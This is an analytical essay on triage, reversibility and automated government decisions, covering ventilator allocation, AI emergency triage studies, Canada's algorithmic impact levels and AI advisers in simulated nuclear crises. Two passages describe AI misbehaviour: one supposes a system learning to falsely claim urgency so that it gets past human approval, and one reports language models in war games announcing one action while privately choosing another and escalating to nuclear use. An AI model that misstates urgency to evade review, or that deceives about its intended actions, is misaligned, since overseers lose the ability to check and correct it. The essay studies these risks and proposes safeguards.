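The New York guidelines treat ventilator use as a trial. The officer reassesses each patient after 48 hours, after 120 hours, and then every 48 hours, and patients must show improvement to qualify to keep the ventilator. If a red patient is waiting, the officer can take a ventilator from a blue patient who has failed an assessment, or from a yellow one if no blue patient is on a ventilator. Red patients keep theirs even if another red patient is waiting. Before a decision takes effect, families can appeal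 only on procedural grounds, such as the officer overlooking a relevant criterion. Reviewers later go through all cases to check that staff followed the guidelines and to improve future decisions.

Whether taking a ventilator away is worse than never providing one is disputed. *Allocation of Ventilators in a Public Health Disaster*, by Powell, Christ and Birkhead, describes an earlier version of the guidelines that already proposed both withholding and withdrawing ventilators. Suppose two patients who need the same ventilator arrive an hour apart, the first with a 20 percent chance of surviving on it and the second with a 70 percent chance. If they had arrived together, the second would have got it. Letting the first keep it because they arrived an hour earlier saves half a life fewer on average. A ban on withdrawal would also give doctors a reason to refuse a ventilator to someone with uncertain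 chances, since they could never take it back. Allowing withdrawal makes the first decision reversible for the hospital, which can then try treatment on more people.

Taking a ventilator from one patient to give to another is rarely reversible for the first, who may die soon afterwards. Objectors may say that removing a ventilator kills the patient, while withholding one lets the patient die. The patient and family have also come to depend on the treatment, and people who fear losing a ventilator may avoid the hospital. Germany passed a law in 2022 that barred reallocating treatment already under way, but its constitutional court struck the law down in 2025 because the federal parliament had no power to make it.

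The case for withdrawing a ventilator is stronger if staff have told the family from the beginning that its use is a trial, as the New York guidelines recommend. Even so, the New York task force didn't treat withdrawing a ventilator as equivalent to withholding one in every case. It refused to take ventilators from people who live with them at home, partly because many would die. If one of those people goes to hospital, though, the ordinary triage rules apply, which may discourage them from seeking care.

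The guidelines were voluntary, and the task force acknowledged that nobody had tested them. In 2020, as Covid-19 patients filled New York's hospitals, Governor Andrew Cuomo maintained that triage should not be necessary. Hospitals began working out common guidelines among themselves, according to a news article archived by News Sniffer. Rules made in advance are of limited use if the leader who must put them into effect won't admit that the emergency has come. The task force had designed its timetable for influenza, but many Covid-19 patients needed a ventilator for well over a week. A test of improvement after 48 hours might have taken ventilators away from some patients who would have recovered slowly. The guidelines did call for staff to collect data during a pandemic and revise the rules.

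### Tests of AI triage in 2025 and 2026

Few researchers have tested AI triage prospectively, meaning on patients as they arrive. A 2025 review by Yi and colleagues found seven such studies, according to *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence–Based Nursing Interventions for Chronic Illness Care*.

The most favourable recent result comes from a large public hospital in Istanbul. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) compared three groups of 6,000 patients. Nurses rated one group with an AI tool called Infermedica, one with the Emergency Severity Index and one with the Manchester Triage System, which is common in Europe. Complications occurred in 4.4 percent of patients in the AI group, 7.2 percent in the Emergency Severity Index group and 10.3 percent in the Manchester group. The odds of dying in the department were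 39 percent lower with the AI tool than with the Emergency Severity Index.

These differences seem too large to come only from sorting patients better. Boğa describes the study both as randomised and as observational, and warns against concluding that the AI tool caused the improvement. The study left out patients who had unstable vital signs or immediately needed life-saving treatment, so it can't show how the tool handles the sickest patients. The study measured triage errors by reviewing 900 files. Other hospitals would have to repeat the result before anyone relied on it.

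Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, ran a more convincing test of a narrower question. For two months, more than 500 nurses in seven hospitals predicted at triage which patients would need admission, and researchers compared their predictions with a machine-learning model's. The test covered nearly 50,000 visits, according to *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. The model identified 70.8 percent of the patients the hospitals later admitted, and the nurses identified 64.8 percent, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Combining the nurses' predictions with the model's did no better than using the model alone, which is evidence that a person's judgment does not always improve an AI system's.

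Whether a patient is admitted to hospital is a poor measure of how urgently they need care. An elderly man with pneumonia may need a week in hospital but be able to wait an hour for a bed, while a woman with a severe allergic reaction needs treatment within minutes and may go home that evening. The Mount Sinai study therefore doesn't show whether the model would miss fewer emergencies.

Small studies can't show this either. Alomari, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department*, compared ChatGPT with doctors on 138 patients in Riyadh, excluding those who needed immediate resuscitation. Sax and colleagues found undertriage they considered meaningful in about 1.1 percent of visits. At that rate, a sample of 138 would contain one or two cases. A prospective study of children, *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial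 intelligence?*, found that using ChatGPT and Grok through the web caused delays.

Commercial interests are another reason for caution. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026) evaluated the economics of the tool TriageGO in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, and several of them work for Danaher, the company behind the tool.

*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage. In four pooled studies of adults, the AI model gave a patient who became critically ill a higher risk score than one who did not about 87 percent of the time. The researchers also estimated that, per 10,000 visits, AI might miss 12 to 38 fewer critical cases but raise 45 to 120 more false alarms, or roughly three or four for each extra case caught. That seems worthwhile unless the department is already full. But the estimate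 comes from a model with assumed rates of illness, and the researchers do not claim that AI triage has improved patients' health.

The clearest measurements of missed emergencies come from written cases. In February 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai published a test of ChatGPT Health, which gives medical advice to the public. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the test as the tool's first independent safety evaluation. Doctors wrote 60 cases, and the researchers varied the circumstances of each to get 960 responses. The tool rated 52 percent of emergencies as less urgent than they were and 65 percent of non-urgent cases as more urgent than they were, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical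 emergencies* reports that the tool recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes but told patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

Other tests were more encouraging. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini both recognised all five emergencies, while the symptom checker of Britain's NHS 111 service referred one for a phone call from a nurse. Five cases are too few to establish much. The review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found undertriage rates between 2 and 17.2 percent, and none of the studies it covered reported serious harm from AI triage.

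A model's own confidence is a poor guide to which cases a hospital should send to a person. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated 23 emergencies as less urgent than they were and reported high confidence each time, as they did for nearly all their other answers. *ELICITED* (2026) found that models could also make severe errors in longer exchanges without a matching drop in confidence. It would be safer for a person to check cases chosen by other signs, such as an abnormal heart rate, and a random sample of the rest.

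### From patients to state decisions

Triage works as well as it does partly because nurses see so many similar cases. If a protocol goes seriously wrong in 1.1 percent of visits, a hospital can expect 30 such errors in about 2,700 visits, which a busy hospital has in two weeks. A government that opens the gates of a failing dam once in fifty years could never measure its error rate this way, and the same problem affects rules about when to use force.

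Hospitals also usually learn within hours or days how their patients did, whereas a ministry that changes the school curriculum may wait fifteen years for results, and by then many other things will have changed too. Fast feedback lets researchers compare triage protocols. Mirhaghi (2025), in *Comment on van wegen et al*, discusses a study in which 12.4 percent of patients in the least urgent category of a Dutch system died in hospital, compared with 0.8 percent under the Emergency Severity Index. The patients may have differed, but a hospital can use figures like these to decide where to look. The feedback can also mislead. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) points out that a patient whom a nurse correctly rates as urgent may avoid intensive care or death because treatment came in time, which makes the rating look like overtriage.

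Triage nurses and their patients also broadly agree on the aim, which is to prevent death and serious harm. This agreement weakens when treating one patient means another will die, as the dispute over ventilators shows. Governments often have no agreed aim from the start, as when a council has to decide whether to close a village school.

The analogy therefore fits best where an agency handles many similar cases with an agreed goal, as in inspecting restaurants or repairing street lights. It is a poor fit for decisions such as going to war or reforming pensions, although these are among the decisions where sorting matters most.

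Triage also differs from the proposal because it sorts patients rather than decisions, and the two treat urgency in nearly opposite ways. The most urgent patient is seen first, often by several doctors. Under the proposal, an urgent decision may get less human attention than any other, because officials act on the AI recommendation at once. A triage rating also settles only who goes first, and a doctor still examines the patient and chooses the treatment, whereas officials who adopt an AI recommendation quickly can skip the comparable step of examining the case themselves.

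AI could do a job similar to a triage nurse's by deciding which cases people look at first. A city might receive 300 reports of unsafe buildings in a week and have enough inspectors to visit 60. An AI system could rank the reports, put likely gas leaks at the top, and rank the remaining 240 again each morning as new information came in. If it ranked a dangerous building too low, a later ranking or a second call could still correct the mistake, though residents might die before then. Inspectors would decide whether anyone had to leave home. The success of hospital triage would be poor evidence that the system could safely order evacuations itself.

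## Who classifies decisions, and how classification fails

A ministry that classifies its own decisions may gain a lot from a low rating, because it can then launch a new system sooner and run it with fewer staff. A triage nurse has no such incentive to understate a patient's urgency. Canada's federal departments have rated their own automated decisions since 2019, under a scheme based partly on reversibility.

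### Canada's four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies when software makes an administrative decision or helps an official make one. An administrative decision, such as whether to grant a permit or a benefit, affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The government launched the directive in March 2019 and required new systems to comply from April 2020, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Before a department uses a system, it must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The answers place the system at one of four levels.

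The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* originally described each level by the effects that decisions at that level would often have. The table combines those descriptions with the main requirements in the 2023 version.

| Level | Score | Typical effects | Outside experts consulted | Who may make the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
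| I | 0–25% | "Reversible and brief" | None | The system | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | At least one | The system | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | At least one | A person | The department's top official |
| IV | 76–100% | "Irreversible and perpetual" | At least two | A person | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

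The experts can come from universities, government bodies, non-profit groups or contractors, and the department must publish their review or a summary of it. The department could publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts.

Human involvement changes most between Levels II and III. At Level II, software may refuse someone a benefit without any official looking at the case, whereas at Level III a person must make the final decision. None of the descriptions mentions how soon a decision is needed, so the scheme covers reversibility and stakes but has no real test of urgency.

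Reversibility has since become less prominent. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed longer descriptions of each level that also cover the type of technology, the people affected and the sensitivity of the data. Level I effects would be "easily reversible, and brief". The proposals also required that staff be able to override the system at every level and that a senior official approve even Level I systems. The government amended the directive in June 2025, and its summary of the changes mentions greater transparency, stronger senior accountability, and better testing and monitoring.

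### How the score works

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* currently has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data account for 55 of those points and questions about impact for 52, the two largest shares. Another 41 questions, about how the department will reduce the risks, are worth up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80 percent of those 77 points can deduct 15 percent from its risk score.

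Suppose a housing department wants a model to decide which tenants lose a rent subsidy. The model scores 91 of the 169 risk points, or 54 percent, which puts it at Level III. If it earns 61 points for reducing risks, just under 80 percent of those available, it stays at that level. If it earns 62, its risk score falls to about 77 points, or 46 percent, and it drops to Level II. One extra point, perhaps for consulting another group, would remove the requirement that a person make the final decision, even though tenants who lost their homes after a mistake would be no easier to rehouse.

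*Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2025) includes a single question on reversibility, with four possible answers. Other questions cover how long the effects last and how badly they could harm people's rights, health or finances. But a system that scored the maximum on every impact question and nothing elsewhere would have only 31 percent of the points, which would place it at Level II. This is unlikely, since such a harmful system would probably also score points for using personal data. Still, adding up the points lets low scores on data or software offset a permanent harm. A minimum level would prevent this. For example, any system with "irreversible" effects could be placed at Level III or higher, whatever its total.

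Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. If nobody knows whether an error can be undone, the department rates it as reversible, which gives the department a reason not to find out. It would be safer to give unknown answers the highest score, since officials who thought that score too harsh could then look for evidence.

Reversibility is also hard to judge for a real system. Canada's immigration department has published an assessment of software that sorts visitor visa applications from abroad. The software can find a routine applicant eligible, but an officer still checks for security and criminal concerns. Officers examine the other applications in full, and the software can't refuse anyone. The department rated the system Level II. A visitor can apply again after a wrong refusal, so an official might reasonably call the refusal reversible.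 But like the student who lost a year over her visa, the visitor can't recover what she missed in the meantime. The department gave people a larger role than Level II required.

### Have departments complied?

Departments were slow to publish assessments. Early on, only one had been published, which the Treasury Board had submitted itself, according to Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. By August 2024, more than four years after new systems had to comply, 22 had been published (World Privacy Forum, 2024).

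Canada published its first federal register of AI systems in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) counted 409 systems in it, from 42 departments and agencies. The number of assessments equals about 5 percent of that total, but this doesn't establish the share of systems assessed, because the two counts are more than a year apart. Many of the systems probably fall outside the directive, since 86 percent are for internal use, but the register doesn't settle how many should have had an assessment. The paper also found that the register's entries describe the technology but leave out much of what staff do with it, such as when they use their own judgment. An outsider would need this information to check whether a department had chosen the right level.

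The quality of the assessments also varies. Deshaies, a Treasury Board official, acknowledged this in World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, though he thought the assessments had improved. He suggested that departments that work with his team produce more robust assessments, but they aren't required to work with it. According to openparliament.ca, a witness who had worked on the directive told members of parliament that departments had asked what standard they needed to meet and that nobody had developed one.

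Some agencies never have to classify their systems. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive does not cover the tax agency, the armed forces, national security systems, or unmodified systems from before April 2020. Software that only does calculations or applies clear legal rules is also exempt. Before any questionnaire, someone has to decide whether a rule is clear. Under such an exemption, officials who sincerely believed the law allowed Robodebt's income averaging might have called it a calculation and never assessed it.

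The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that a senior official in each department sign a summary of how a system meets the directive, and that the Secretariat publish an annual overview. A signature makes one person answerable, which may help, but that person usually runs the program that would use the system. Australia's experience suggests that a duty to publish is not enough on its own. Region (2026) reported that a year after Australian agencies had to publish statements on their use of AI, many of the statements were hard to find and some lacked required information.

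### Letting software approve but not refuse

The Canadian visa system lets software act quickly in one direction only. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes a similar rule for humanitarian aid. The software may rank households and build a queue for people to review, but it "may not reject anyone on its own". Nowak reasons that a wasted trip is a small loss, whereas a family wrongly refused aid may go hungry.

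A rule that treats refusals more strictly than approvals is simpler than a questionnaire, because nobody has to score a whole benefits system as reversible or irreversible. The rule is asymmetric because wrong refusals are usually harder to undo than wrong approvals. Canada's directive has a milder version, which requires departments at the higher impact levels to explain any denial of a benefit or service to the person affected.

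When money is limited, however, a low place in the queue can amount to a refusal. Nowak describes a program in Togo that used mobile-phone data to find the poorest 29 percent of households. In a rural evaluation, it missed 53 percent of those eligible. Most of the government's practical alternatives, which chose whole areas instead of households, would have missed even more. Suppose a program has money for 290 of 1,000 households and staff review only the 400 the software ranks highest. The other 600 have no chance of aid, even though the software rejected nobody. Staff could also review a random sample of those 600 to estimate how many eligible households the ranking misses.

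Delay can have the same effect. Suppose an office receives 10,000 claims a month. Its software approves 7,000 immediately and sends 3,000 to caseworkers, who can handle 2,500. After a year, 6,000 claims are waiting, and a new one takes more than two months to reach a caseworker. A deadline for human review would help. Caseworkers may also assume something is wrong with a claim because the software didn't approve it. Mixing some randomly chosen claims into their pile, without marking them, would help with this.

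Whether a wrong approval or a wrong refusal is safer depends on the decision. If a police force uses software to screen gun licence applications, a wrong approval could lead to a death, while a wrong refusal usually means that someone waits for an appeal. The software might therefore be allowed to refuse provisionally but never to approve. The rule should let software act alone only where its mistakes are easier to undo.

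Nowak has not trained the model on real data, and the tests used an artificial population, so the tests are not evidence that the rule protects people in practice.

### Agencies that score themselves

A department that wants a new system has a strong incentive to see its effects as reversible. Even an honest official who has spent two years on a project will tend to remember that claimants can appeal and forget how few of them do.

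The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much can depend on a self-assigned rating. Boeing employees carried out much of the safety work on behalf of the US aviation regulator. They rated an unwanted activation of new flight-control software as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because they assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. The rating meant the software needed less demanding analysis. In 2018 and 2019, two of the aircraft crashed after the software repeatedly pushed their noses down, and 346 people died.

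Canada's 2023 rules had a similar weakness. Peer review applied only at Level II and above, so a department's own score decided whether any outsider would check the system. A department that underrated a risky system as Level I would avoid the review most likely to find the mistake. Under the 2024 proposals, experts would review the questionnaire as well as the system, but still only at Level II and above. A central office could close this gap by rechecking a random sample of Level I assessments.

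It also matters who chooses and pays the reviewer. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been hiring their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less.

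The researchers made several changes at once, so it isn't certain which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than reversibility. Even so, a government could copy the arrangement fairly cheaply by having a central office assign and pay the experts who review each system.

Outside classifiers are biased toward caution. They will be blamed if they approve a system that does serious harm, but few people will notice the families who wait too long for help when approval is delayed. Classifiers should therefore have to meet a deadline and estimate the harm from delay. The agency could be allowed to choose a stricter level on its own and need outside agreement only for a looser one. Commanders may similarly tighten their rules of engagement on their own.

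The European Union's AI Act leaves much of the judgment about whether a system is high-risk to the company that supplies it. A supplier can claim that a system on the high-risk list is exempt if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. Under the draft guidelines that Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) describes, a supplier can't exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". This limit is sensible because human approval can be a formality.

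### Splitting a decision into small parts

An agency can also get a low rating by dividing a decision into smaller steps. Suppose a welfare office uses one program to estimate people's income, a second to compare the estimate with their claims, a third to send letters, and a fourth to register a debt if nobody replies. Each step looks minor, and sending a letter is easily reversible, but together the programs can take money from someone who owes nothing.

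Canada's guide partly prevents this, because it covers a program that makes one decision in a series even if an official makes the last one. But each program may still get its own low score. The EU's draft guidelines go further. If several components are meant to jointly influence a decision about someone, the supplier must classify them as a single system, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *High-risk AI system guidance published* (2026).

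A size threshold can fail even if nobody dishonestly divides a large project to stay below it, because the harm from many small projects can add up. Ireland required an environmental study only for peat-cutting projects above a certain size. In 1999 the European Court of Justice found that no peat project had ever had such a study, although machines had greatly increased small-scale cutting and the country was steadily losing valuable bogs. The Court held that Ireland had broken EU law by ignoring the cumulative effect of small projects.

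The Canadian questionnaire has a similar gap. It asks what proportion of a department's clients a system will affect, but not how many. The answer is therefore higher for a system used on all 200 applicants for a rare permit than for one used on 1 million of 5 million pensioners.

One remedy is to limit the total number of decisions as well as the risk of each. For example, an office might let a model send its first 500 debt notices, then stop it automatically until staff have fully examined 100 of them. If 10 percent of the notices are wrong, the sample will almost certainly contain at least one mistake, and the office will have harmed about 50 people instead of many thousands. The limit should apply to the whole chain of programs. Otherwise the agency could avoid it by splitting the work again.

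### False urgency

Officials sometimes claim urgency falsely, and they have a motive to do so if urgent cases skip review. Between 2003 and 2005, the FBI sent telephone companies at least 739 letters that cited an emergency and asked for customers' records immediately. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that in many cases no emergency had existed. Many of the letters also promised subpoenas that officials had not requested. The companies couldn't easily check these claims, and the letters became routine.

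The share of cases that officials call urgent is therefore worth tracking. If a police force describes 5 percent of its searches as urgent one year and 40 percent the next, either crime has changed a great deal or officers are using the label differently. After-the-fact authorisation, which EU police need for urgent face recognition, helps only if a refusal has consequences. A reviewer could require officials to record how much time they had and how long a full review would have taken, then compare those figures with what happened. An office that repeatedly claimed to have only an hour and then waited three days before acting should temporarily lose the right to use the urgent procedure.

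Elaine Scarry, a Harvard scholar of literature, argues in *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011) that leaders often claim an emergency to persuade people to stop thinking. She replies that good emergency action comes from earlier thought. Someone who gives a stranger chest compressions acts within seconds, but doctors worked out the method over years and the rescuer practised it beforehand. Hospital triage supports her view, but her answer works less well for unforeseen emergencies, because there is no practised method to follow.

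Careful reviewers may also disagree about whether an emergency was real. In February 2022 Canada's government used its Emergencies Act against protesters who had blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. The Act requires a public inquiry afterwards. The judge who led the inquiry concluded, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal threshold, but a federal judge ruled in 2024 that it had not. Ministers still had to explain their reasoning in public at the inquiry, which gives the next government a reason to be careful.

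Adversaries claim urgency to stop people from checking. A fraudster who impersonates a minister may insist that the department send money within the hour. The best defence is a short check that doesn't rely on anything in the message, such as calling the minister's office on a number the department already has. The call takes a few minutes, so there is usually time for it even in a real emergency.

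An AI system might also report urgency falsely without any intention to deceive. If developers train a model on past cases and reward it when officials approve its requests, and officials approved urgent requests more often, the model may learn to describe its requests as urgent. A system that pursues a goal on its own might also learn that claiming an emergency gets it past a slow approval step. Before letting a system skip review because time is short, an agency should require evidence from outside the system, such as a river gauge reading or a legal deadline in the file. It could also plant test cases with known deadlines and measure how often the system overstates their urgency.

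If no independent evidence is available in time, the system could take a holding action that people can easily undo. For example, it might pause a suspicious payment for two hours rather than cancel it.

### Measures that outlast the emergency

Even a genuine emergency can lead to a lasting change that nobody chose. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the US government grew like a ratchet, expanding during wars and depressions and never shrinking all the way back afterwards. Agencies formed in a crisis kept their staff and found new work, and people came to accept powers they would once have opposed.

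New York's rent controls began as federal wartime price controls in 1943, and some apartments are still under rules that descend from them. Their survival doesn't prove that they have outlived their purpose, because the housing shortage may be real. The city keeps its broader rent rules in force by declaring a housing emergency every three years, which it can do only if a survey finds that fewer than 5 percent of rental homes are vacant.

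Higgs's account also doesn't explain all government growth. US federal spending fell by more than half after the Second World War, and much of the later growth came from pensions and health care, which Congress mostly debated in peacetime. His argument is more convincing for legal powers and administrative habits than for total spending.

Sunset clauses, which end a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, are the usual remedy, but their record is mixed. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gave 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions an end date of December 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent and set a new date for the other two. It kept renewing those two until they lapsed in March 2020, more than 18 years after the attacks. The sunset clause in Britain's Coronavirus Act, passed in March 2020, worked better. Members of parliament voted to keep the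 act's temporary powers at each six-monthly review, but most of those powers still ended two years after it passed.

These cases suggest that an end date works best if the public can see that the emergency is over. People noticed when the lockdowns ended, but hardly anyone outside a benefits office would notice that its software was still refusing claims without human review. An emergency permission for fast adoption should therefore expire automatically, and any renewal should require new evidence about errors and delays. Suppose an agency lets a model decide flood claims alone for 90 days. To renew the permission, the agency might have to show that the backlog still exists and that a random sample of the model's decisions had an acceptable error rate, and the permission would end if it had not collected that sample.

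### Losing the ability to go back

An expiry date achieves little if the agency can no longer work without the system, as with the planning office that stopped replacing its planners. Even staff who stay can lose a skill fairly quickly. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found a growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced the system and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so the two groups of patients may have differed, but it is a reason to worry about an agency whose staff have not decided a case without AI for five years.

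Canada's questionnaire asks whether a non-automated alternative is planned and available if the system fails for an extended period. The 2023 directive also required recovery plans for higher-level systems. In 2024 officials proposed dropping that requirement because the government's security policies already required such plans. The change would avoid duplication, but a plan for a computer failure may cover only a temporary outage. To reverse a decision to automate, an office must be able to work without the system permanently.

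Plans also need testing. In January 2017 an engineer at the software company GitLab accidentally deleted its main database. On paper, the deletion looked easily reversible because the company had five methods for backing up or copying its data, but none of them worked reliably. The company recovered most of the data from a copy that an engineer happened to have made by hand six hours earlier.

A government office could practise going back to human decisions by having staff decide a random 5 percent of claims without AI. At 10,000 claims a month and half an hour per claim, this would take 250 hours a month, a little less than the work of two full-time staff. It would preserve skills and show how long a full return to human decisions would take. If staff compared their answers with the model's, the office would also learn how often the two disagree, which it needs to know to choose between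 fast adoption and deliberation. Once a year it might switch the system off for a day, since a small sample won't show whether the whole office can cope.

The rehearsal needs protected funding. Those two staff will look unnecessary in any year when the system works well, so a manager under pressure to save money may cut them first.

### Could AI do the classifying?

Human officials classify whole systems, but two cases in the same system may need different treatment. Stopping a housing payment may be easy to correct for someone with savings and disastrous for someone whose landlord has already begun an eviction. A questionnaire about the system cannot identify the person facing eviction, but an AI model that reads every file might.

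An agency could let AI move cases to slower review but not to faster review. Suppose an office normally makes 10,000 decisions to stop a payment quickly, and 200 of them would cause lasting harm if wrong. A model flags 600 cases for full review, including 150 of those 200. If each review takes 20 minutes, staff spend 200 hours on them. The model misses the other 50, but the people affected are no worse off than before, as long as the office doesn't cut its other checks because it trusts the model.

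Letting AI decide which cases can skip human review is riskier. If the same model recommends stopping a payment and rates that decision as reversible, one misreading of the file may make both judgments wrong. A model that overlooks an eviction notice, for example, will miss a reason both to keep paying and to slow down. A separate model would help only if it made different mistakes. Someone who learned how the classifier worked could also shape an application to avoid review.

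Under Canada's guide, software that sorts applications by complexity using criteria it worked out itself is an automated decision system, so the department has to assess the classifier too. If another AI model did that assessment, someone would have to assess that model as well, so at some point an accountable person has to decide how much error is acceptable and which cases must always go to a human. AI could still help that person, for example by searching published assessments for contradictory answers, such as one that describes a system's effects as fully reversible when the system can lead to someone's deportation.

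## Should irreversible decisions be left to slow human deliberation?

If some cases must always go to a person, decisions that nobody can undo seem the obvious ones to choose. The argument for reserving them has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Irreversible errors are the worst errors a government can make.
2. Slow human deliberation reduces them.
3. Governments have time to deliberate before an irreversible decision, or can make time by preparing in advance.
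4. Governments should therefore leave irreversible decisions to slow human deliberation.

The conclusion that irreversible decisions should be left to slow human deliberation requires both that the decision be slow and that a person make it, and either requirement can be met without the other. A president might launch missiles after six minutes' thought, while an AI system might spend a week testing its own plan against objections. Evidence that haste causes mistakes is a reason to go slowly, but it doesn't establish that a person has to do the thinking.

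### Permanent errors and grave errors

An error can be permanent without doing much harm, like the loss of a wisdom tooth, so the first premise is more plausible if it covers only errors that are both grave and permanent. It must also cover errors caused by waiting, which can be just as permanent. The premise then supports choosing whichever method leads to fewer such errors, and whether that method is slow human deliberation depends on the evidence.

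### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then privately chose its actual one, which could be different. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent couldn't tell when this had happened.

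The table gives the share of each model's games in which it crossed three thresholds. Tactical nuclear weapons are for use on or near a battlefield, while strategic strikes hit the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

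GPT-5.2 reached all-out war only through simulated accidents, though it had already chosen an option nearly as extreme. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. The models sometimes became less violent, but none ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories that came with them, since a game about a regime's survival and a game about an alliance differ in more than their time limits. The number of games was also small. But if deadlines do have this effect, officials who tested a model without time pressure and found it restrained could get very different advice in an emergency, when they would have the least time to check it.

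*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that such games teach us about language models and very little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. Panda and Reddie aren't surprised that the models escalated, because the best-known books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and to deter enemies, governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Officials express their doubts in private meetings, which models never read about. Panda and Reddie also say tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of games, but in Payne's main results, 95 percent is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear threats or displays.

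League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, got a different result from Payne's. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they put AI players into a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let them set their own goals. The players found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players began using nuclear weapons. They ran each version only a few times. They also don't know which difference from Payne's study mattered, because their players could write their own moves, while Payne's chose from a list.

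If goals are the cause, careful instructions might make an AI adviser much safer. But a real government in a border dispute would very likely give its adviser a goal, and many governments would ask for something close to "settle this on our terms".

None of these games had human players for comparison, so they can't show that people would do better. Payne mentions a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, which supports the premise for models of that time.

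### People checking AI advice

Payne's models gave the orders themselves. In most governments a person would receive the model's advice and could reject it, so the value of human deliberation depends partly on whether people reject bad advice and accept good advice.

Legal scholars often assume that soldiers will defer to AI systems that recommend targets. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) complains that these scholars rarely have evidence for this. He, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested the assumption in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a close replica of an AI targeting aid that a military has used, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

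Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. The gap was widest when the strike would do a lot of harm to civilians, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is an unwillingness to rely on a computer even when it is right.

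The result eases the concern that soldiers will rubber-stamp AI recommendations, but they could approve fewer strikes without approving fewer wrong ones. Soldiers who distrust an AI system in general will reject its good recommendations along with its bad ones. Those in the study may also have trusted the human officers too much. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

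*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment that measured whether participants' answers were right or wrong. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

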